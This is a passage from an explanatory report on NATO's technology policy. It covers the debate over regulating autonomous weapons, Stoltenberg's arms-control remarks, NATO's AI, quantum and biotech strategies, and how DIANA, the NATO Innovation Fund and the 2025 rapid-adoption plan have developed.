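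NATO replies in its summary that existing law already applies. That is correct, and existing law has the advantage of covering weapons not yet invented. Under humanitarian law, an attacker must distinguish soldiers from civilians and must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain. The dispute is about whether a commander has made those judgements by launching a drone that will choose its target an hour later. Governments can read the existing law either way. Campaigners consider it insufficient because a treaty could set a common answer. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has gone further and called for international law to ban machines that take lives "without human control and judgment", Common Dreams reported in 2026.

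Midway through the CCW review conference in November 2026, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). On 21 November the conference agreed to start work on rules, with a target date of 2028, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). The Science Diplomat reported that states left open whether the rules would be legally binding. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reported that most states wanted a binding agreement but described the United States and Russia as reluctant to accept one. The American position also matters inside NATO, because the Alliance cannot adopt a stricter common policy without the consent of its largest member.

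### Stoltenberg on AI weapons and arms control

Stoltenberg raised these weapons at NATO's arms control conferences well before the autonomy plan. In Brussels on 23 October 2019, he listed drones, autonomous weapons, AI and biotechnology among technologies that "can all be weaponised". He added that, in general, international rules did not constrain their military use. He was probably referring to specific arms control limits, like those treaties place on warheads, since arms control was the subject of his speech. If so, his remark does not conflict with NATO's later position that humanitarian law covers all weapons.

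He also said that the traditional method of arms control, counting weapons and measuring ranges, would not work because "we cannot count algorithms as we do warheads". He suggested norms for military uses of certain technologies, to bring transparency and predictability. According to NATO's transcript, however, the two sets of proposals he said were already under way concerned missile technology and the verification of disarmament, not AI weapons.

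In Copenhagen in September 2021, Stoltenberg again called for new rules and standards for AI and autonomous platforms, and said he expected the next Strategic Concept to address NATO's role in arms control. The Concept did so, but did not include these technologies. An audience member asked whether the West needed a new version of COCOM, the Cold War system of controls on exports to the Soviet bloc. According to NATO's transcript, Stoltenberg did not propose reviving it, but warned against investing heavily in advanced technologies and then making them easily available to countries that could turn them into threatening weapons. In the same answer he promoted DIANA as a way to keep NATO's technological edge. His position had the same weakness as the Reflection Group's arms control agenda, because he wanted both common rules and a technological lead for the Allies.

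Stoltenberg made his most ambitious statement on 18 April 2023, in a video address to the conference in Washington. He said NATO was determined to develop a "universal gold standard" for the responsible use of new technologies in defence, starting from its AI principles. Asked by a Danish official how to engage China, he replied that the next step would be to discuss those principles with Beijing and "perhaps agree on some rules of the road", according to NATO. The Japan Times (2023) reported this as a wish to strike a deal with China. Stoltenberg's wording was more tentative, and the only follow-up he described was regular contact between his staff and officials in Beijing and other capitals.

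In the three speeches he asked for norms, standards and transparency but did not propose a ban. In Washington he did not mention the CCW, although NATO had endorsed it as a forum six months earlier. He also spoke about using new technology to check compliance with arms control agreements. His successor, Mark Rutte, returned to this theme in March 2026, when he told a conference that AI could strengthen verification, according to NATO.

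### Quantum technology, biotechnology and generative AI

Foreign ministers approved NATO's first quantum strategy on 28 November 2023, and NATO released a summary in January 2024. The strategy's goal is a "quantum-ready" Alliance. The most definite of its eight desired outcomes is for NATO to move its own encryption to methods that a quantum computer cannot break. The summary sets no date for this, and it makes action against hostile investment in quantum companies voluntary for Allies. It describes the ethical questions as less obvious than those of AI or biotechnology.

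Stoltenberg had a visible part in one element of this strategy, the Transatlantic Quantum Community of governments, companies and researchers. In September 2023 he called for a network to improve cooperation on quantum technologies. NATO records the community's first meeting on 2 July 2024.

NATO published its strategy on biotechnology and human enhancement on 12 April 2024. According to the accompanying announcement, defence ministers had adopted it in February, though NATO's later timeline puts the endorsement in April. NATO gave modest examples of possible uses: sensors that detect biological and chemical threats, wearable health devices, and materials that help protect and heal soldiers. The strategy itself goes further, and Washington Examiner's *NATO plans to ‘leverage human enhancement technologies’* quotes a passage about enabling people "to operate beyond normal human limits or abilities".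 Enhancement of that kind raises further questions, such as whether a soldier can refuse it. The strategy has six principles of its own, according to the legal news site JD Supra. A US commission on biotechnology welcomed the strategy for openly addressing many important aspects of the field, including security and responsible use (NSCEB (2024)).

In July 2024, at Stoltenberg's last summit, leaders in Washington endorsed a revised AI strategy. The main reason for the revision was generative AI, which produces text, computer code, images and sound. NATO wanted to use it "as soon as possible" where it applied. The revised strategy kept the six principles and expanded the list of desired outcomes from six to nine. The list included a network for testing AI across the Alliance, partly through DIANA's test centres.

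Under one of these outcomes, allies were to take measurable steps to integrate AI through commitments in NATO's defence planning process, much as the Reflection Group had advised in 2020. This gave the strategy more influence over national forces. The revised strategy also listed issues that still needed attention, including accountability when humans and machines work together. NATO had made accountability one of its principles almost three years earlier.

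### From seven priority areas to nine

Ministers changed the 2019 list of seven technologies twice. In February 2022 they added novel materials and manufacturing, and energy and propulsion, which made nine. A year later they added next-generation communications networks, such as 5G and 6G, and removed data, on the grounds that it had become part of NATO's ordinary work. The number has stayed at nine. NATO's timeline shows that six of the areas have a policy of their own:

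| Technology | On the list since | Main policy |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2019 | Strategy of 2021, revised in 2024 |
| Autonomy | 2019 | Implementation plan of 2022 |
| Quantum technologies | 2019 | Strategy of 2023 |
| Biotechnology and human enhancement | 2019 | Strategy of 2024 |
| Space | 2019 | Policy of 2019 |
| Hypersonic technologies | 2019 | None in the timeline |
| Novel materials and manufacturing | 2022 | None in the timeline |
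| Energy and propulsion | 2022 | None in the timeline |
| Next-generation communications networks | 2023 | Strategy of 2026 |

In November 2026 NATO still treated "Foster and Protect" as its overall strategy, and listed the AI, quantum and communications strategies as current. It read the original AI strategy and the 2024 revision together, so the revision had not replaced the original. The six AI principles also remained in use outside NATO headquarters, as the NATO Innovation Fund appended them to its investment policy of July 2026 (NIF (2026)). NATO named biotechnology among the fields in which Allies had established strategies, but did not list a biotechnology strategy among the current ones. The autonomy plan appeared only in the timeline, with no sign that NATO had revised or withdrawn it.

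## What was built and what changed after Stoltenberg, 2021 to 2026

At the Brussels summit in June 2021, NATO leaders agreed to create two bodies, DIANA and the NATO Innovation Fund. DIANA gives start-ups grants and helps them test their products, while the fund buys shares in them. After a briefing by David van Weel a week after the summit, Tigner reported in *NATO countries to finance disruptive technologies with EUR70 million-a-year fund* that all 30 Allies would pay for DIANA but that each could choose whether to join the fund.

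### How DIANA works

Foreign ministers approved DIANA's charter in April 2022, and it opened its first office, at Imperial College London, in March 2023. Its main programme is a competition with four steps:

1. DIANA publishes a set of military problems, which it calls challenges. The first three covered undersea sensing, energy resilience and secure information sharing, as Sprenger (2023), in *NATO picks first flock of startup pitches in push for fresh tech*, reported.
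2. Companies send in proposals. For the 2027 programme, NATO DIANA (2026) announced six challenges on 1 June and gave applicants until 3 July.
3. The chosen companies each receive 100,000 euros and spend six months at an accelerator site, where they get training and meet investors and military users, according to Science|Business' *Innovators hope Nato’s Diana scheme will open doors*. They can also use DIANA's test centres.
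4. DIANA takes a smaller group further. In 2025 and 2026 each company in that group received another 300,000 euros, more testing and help in getting armed forces to adopt its product.

DIANA takes no shares in return for this money. The programme has grown quickly, though mostly at the first stage:

| Programme year | Proposals | Companies chosen | Companies taken further |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Over 1,300 | 44 | 10 |
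| 2025 | Over 2,600 | 72 | 14 |
| 2026 | Over 3,600 | 150 | 15 |

The figures come from NATO, Albon's *NATO shepherds 10 firms whose tech could help the alliance* (2024) and DIANA's announcements (NATO DIANA (2025) for the second year). DIANA doubled its intake in 2026 but took only one more company to the later stage, so a company's chance of getting that far fell from about one in five to one in ten. At the stated rates, grants to the 2026 companies total about 19.5 million euros, a very small sum for military research.

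In March 2024, NATO announced an expansion from 11 accelerator sites to 23 and from 90 test centres to 182. When NATO DIANA (2025) presented the 150 companies in December 2025, it listed more than 200 test centres but only 16 accelerator sites, and did not explain the lower number.

It is much harder to establish whether armed forces have bought anything. NATO DIANA (2026) reported in September that the 15 companies in the later stage were already working with militaries and the defence industry, but it did not name any purchases. Such work could range from a demonstration to an order.

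In July 2026, DIANA and Allied Command Operations together chose ten companies through a competition. The companies' products are to build on Maven Smart System NATO, which the command is already adopting (NATO DIANA, 2026), so the companies at least know who might use their work.

### Who joined the fund

The NATO Innovation Fund is a venture capital fund with 1 billion euros to invest and a planned life of 15 years. Venture capital investors buy shares in young companies in the hope that a few will grow enough to cover the losses on the many that fail. The participating governments supply the fund's money as "limited partners", and professional investors choose the companies.

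Seventeen Allies signed up to the NATO Innovation Fund in October 2021, and van Weel expected others to follow, according to C4ISRNet's *NATO ups the ante on disruptive tech, artificial intelligence* (2021). By the Madrid summit in June 2022, there were 22. Agence Europe's *22 Allies commit to Alliance Innovation Fund* reported that Stoltenberg called it the world's first venture capital fund backed by several states. Finland and Sweden joined the fund as they entered NATO, bringing the number to 24 in March 2024.

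Canada took longer to join the NATO Innovation Fund. Its government said in 2023 that it meant to join, and in April 2024 it promised 107 million Canadian dollars over 20 years. A year later it still had not joined, according to Snyder (2025) in *Canada still outside US$1B NATO innovation fund*. It became the 25th member on 21 November 2026, according to the Department of National Defence's *Canada to Join the NATO Innovation Fund* (2026). Its contribution of about 65 million euros took total commitments past 1.1 billion, according to Dina (2026) in *Canada joins the NATO Innovation Fund, its 25th ally, with €64.6m*.

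Seven Allies remain outside the NATO Innovation Fund: the United States, France, Albania, Croatia, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Slovenia. Slovenia was among the original 17 but is missing from the fund's *The only fund built for the Alliance*, which lists the members as they were before Canada joined.

Their reasons are mostly unclear. In 2021 van Weel spoke only of "a variety of reasons". Snyder points out that the United States already invests heavily in defence technology through DARPA, which would explain a lack of interest but is not an official reason. France's objection to larger common budgets does not apply directly to a voluntary fund, although a government that prefers to spend through national or EU programmes may see little use for it.

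Start-ups cannot receive direct investment from the fund unless their country participates. Glenn Cowan, a Canadian defence investor, told Snyder that the fund had rejected an application from one of his companies, which makes breathing masks for soldiers and first responders, because Canada had not joined the fund. Cowan had a financial interest in Canada joining.

### What it bought, and who left

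The fund announced its first direct investments in June 2024. Reuters (2024) listed them as Fractile, a London chip designer; ARX Robotics, a German maker of ground robots; iCOMAT, a British company that makes lighter materials for vehicles; and Space Forge, a Welsh company that plans to make semiconductors in orbit. The fund also invested in four other venture funds. It now invests about 80 per cent of its budget directly and 20 per cent through such funds, according to *NATO Innovation Fund appoints Nur Özdemir as its newest partner* (Lunden, 2026).

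The evidence of military use is better for the NATO Innovation Fund than for DIANA, although it comes from the fund itself. The fund's *Twenty-four NATO Allies. One mission* counts more than 30 investments. They include Tekever, whose surveillance drones are in service in Ukraine, and Uplift360, a materials company with a contract from Luxembourg's defence directorate. The Royal Navy has tested quantum sensors made by a third company, Aquark. The list cannot show whether the fund helped bring in these customers or whether the companies would have found them anyway.

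The fund's management has been less stable than its membership. By August 2025, four of the five founding partners, who were hired to choose investments, had left or announced that they were leaving. Sifted's *Inside the unravelling of the €1bn NATO Innovation Fund* (2025), based partly on anonymous sources, reports that the team had struggled to agree with the board on strategy. The board had appointed the partners, subject to the governments' approval, whereas partners in a venture firm usually choose each other. One source said that most countries were trying to make the fund invest at home. Fiona Murray, then the vice chair, replied that the team had been hired quickly and that such turnover was normal in a new organisation.

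Sifted also reported concerns about a conflict of interest. Klaus Hommels, who chaired the fund, had founded the investment firm Lakestar, which held shares in at least two companies the fund had also backed and was reportedly raising a defence fund of its own. The NATO Innovation Fund denied that board members had improper influence over investments and said its rules dealt with actual and potential conflicts. Hommels stepped down as chair in September 2025 and became head of a new advisory council, and Murray took over the board (Sraders and Pratty, 2025, *Nato Innovation Fund chair Klaus Hommels steps down following criticism*).

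The fund has since hired new partners and a president. Lunden wrote in June 2026 that the fund was "building back" but that some critics still wanted it to invest faster.

### Did a two-tier alliance appear?

Soare had warned in 2021 that voluntary schemes could divide NATO into technological haves and have-nots. Stoltenberg addressed the same risk that October, saying the fund would ensure Allies did "not miss out" on the latest technology. C4ISRNet reported that van Weel also said DIANA's test centres would give all Allies access to the same level of AI.

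Most central and eastern European Allies joined the fund, while the United States and France, two of the four countries Soare had described as already having national approaches, stayed out. Membership therefore did not split the way she had feared. Some smaller Allies have also taken the lead elsewhere. Estonia and Latvia were among the six countries that agreed in June 2025 to set up a network of NATO test ranges, and Latvia runs the range for uncrewed systems.

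The fund and DIANA still reach some Allies more than others. Apart from the United States and France, the Allies outside the fund are all small states in south-eastern Europe, which have the least national money to replace it. Three of the fund's first four direct investments went to British companies and the other to a German one. NATO responded, according to Euronews (2024), that the fund was also helping to build up technology centres in regions where start-ups had trouble finding capital. DIANA spreads its places more widely, but its 150 companies for 2026 came from 24 of the 32 Allies, and the 15 that advanced came from ten.

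All this concerns where companies are based, whereas Soare was mainly worried about armed forces. A small army can buy a British robot even if its own country has no robotics industry, and a country's many start-ups may sell nothing to its army. Finding out whether the gap between forces has widened would require comparing what each Ally has put into service, and neither DIANA's figures nor the fund's list of investments provides that comparison.

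### Slow buyers and the 24-month limit

A grant or an investment can fund a start-up for a year or two, but a defence ministry can take longer than that to sign a contract. In June 2024, Euronews quoted an admission that defence organisations and governments "are not famous for having fast procurement processes". Cowan made the same complaint about Canada, citing the government's purchase of three surveillance aircraft, which began in 2013 and was finalised in June 2024. By then, he said, Canada's allies were already moving to pilotless aircraft.

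NATO accepted the criticism, and its annual technology report of July 2024, published in Stoltenberg's last months, called for a plan to speed up the adoption of new technology. Leaders endorsed one in The Hague on 25 June 2025, under his successor, Mark Rutte. NATO's *Rapid Adoption Action Plan* (2025) commits Allies to putting new products into use in their armed forces within 24 months of identifying a need. They aim to spend no more than three months on market research, and to finish testing and integration within twelve months of finding a possible solution. If these steps follow one another, nine months remain for everything else, including the contract.

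The plan tackles several causes of delay:

- Ministries are to describe a problem and let companies suggest solutions, instead of writing a long specification in advance.
- Allies that wish to can jointly buy a product that another participating Ally has already selected by competition, without holding a new one.
- Products that pass tests can earn a NATO "Innovation Badge", so that buyers in other countries know what testing they have had.
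- Officials are to accept more risk in how they buy, while still following international law and NATO's principles for responsible use.

The limit applies only "in general", and a footnote allows the time to vary with the maturity and nature of the product. Allies are responsible for carrying out the plan, since nearly all military equipment belongs to them, and they face no penalty for missing the deadline. If an Ally identified a need for a product on the day of the summit, the limit would not expire until June 2027, so it is too early to say whether Allies have kept the promise. NATO has already introduced some supporting measures. The first test range event took place in Finland in December 2025, and a pilot catalogue of products ready for purchase followed in July 2026.

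### Larger budgets and the Ankara summit

In The Hague, Allies also pledged to invest 5 per cent of their economic output each year in defence and related security needs, up from the earlier target of 2 per cent. NATO calls innovation an important aspect of the pledge but sets no share for new technology, and governments can spend much of the increase on tanks and ammunition. The pledge still matters to start-ups because it gives their potential customers more money.

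At the Ankara summit in July 2026, leaders addressed how to make new products in quantity. Their Innovation Scale-Up Package has three parts. NATO published a combined list of what Allies need, so that companies can plan for it. It asked banks and investors for more capital. Rutte said there was still "not nearly enough", according to the NATO Innovation Fund's *A Call to Action, Answered* (2026). NATO also set up the "NATO Engine", a scheme to give companies access to existing factories, especially civilian ones.

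Leaders also announced Drone Edge, a five-year plan to invest over 40 billion dollars in defences against drones. It includes a marketplace for NATO-tested systems and support for training, with the goal of having five times as many drone operators by the end of 2027.

These sums are far larger than those under Stoltenberg. The innovation fund's original 1 billion euros, spread over 15 years, comes to about 67 million euros a year, or 77 million dollars at the 2021 exchange rate. Drone Edge comes to over 8 billion dollars a year, roughly a hundred times as much.

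Investing in companies and buying their products serve different purposes, however, and NATO began with investment, which is cheaper. When the fund buys shares, a company gets cash to develop something that may never succeed. No army receives any equipment, but the fund may later sell the shares at a profit. Private investors can also join in, and the fund says it has attracted 1.52 billion euros from them. When a government buys a counter-drone system, it does not get its money back, but soldiers have something they can use, and the maker has revenue and a customer to show to others. A start-up usually needs investment before it has anything to sell, and orders afterwards to survive.

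### How much was due to Ukraine

NATO's interest in autonomous systems and its worry about slow adoption both predate Russia's full-scale invasion, so the war did not create either.

The war in Ukraine probably explains why drones came to dominate, and why Allies became willing to pay so much for defences against them. Neither public summary of the 2019 roadmap singles out drones from the other technologies. NATO now describes them as a decisive factor on the battlefield, and says Ukraine has been able to resist a larger army partly because it adopts new technology quickly. The evidence that the war influenced fast purchasing is more circumstantial, because the Rapid Adoption Action Plan does not mention Ukraine and justifies the 24-month limit by the pace of technology and competition from rivals.

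NATO and Ukraine also agreed an innovation roadmap at the Washington summit in July 2024, and in November 2025 they launched a joint programme worth up to 50 million euros. Its first competition offered 10 million euros in contracts for air defence and counter-drone systems. NATO (2026) announced that DIANA had signed an agreement with Ukraine on 29 October 2026 to develop and test technologies together. According to The Brussels Times' *NATO and Ukraine deepen tech ties, citing lessons from wartime innovation* (2026), this was DIANA's first agreement with a partner country. DIANA will help Ukrainian companies understand NATO's requirements and find places to test, and NATO expects to learn from Ukraine's experience of adapting its weapons during the war.
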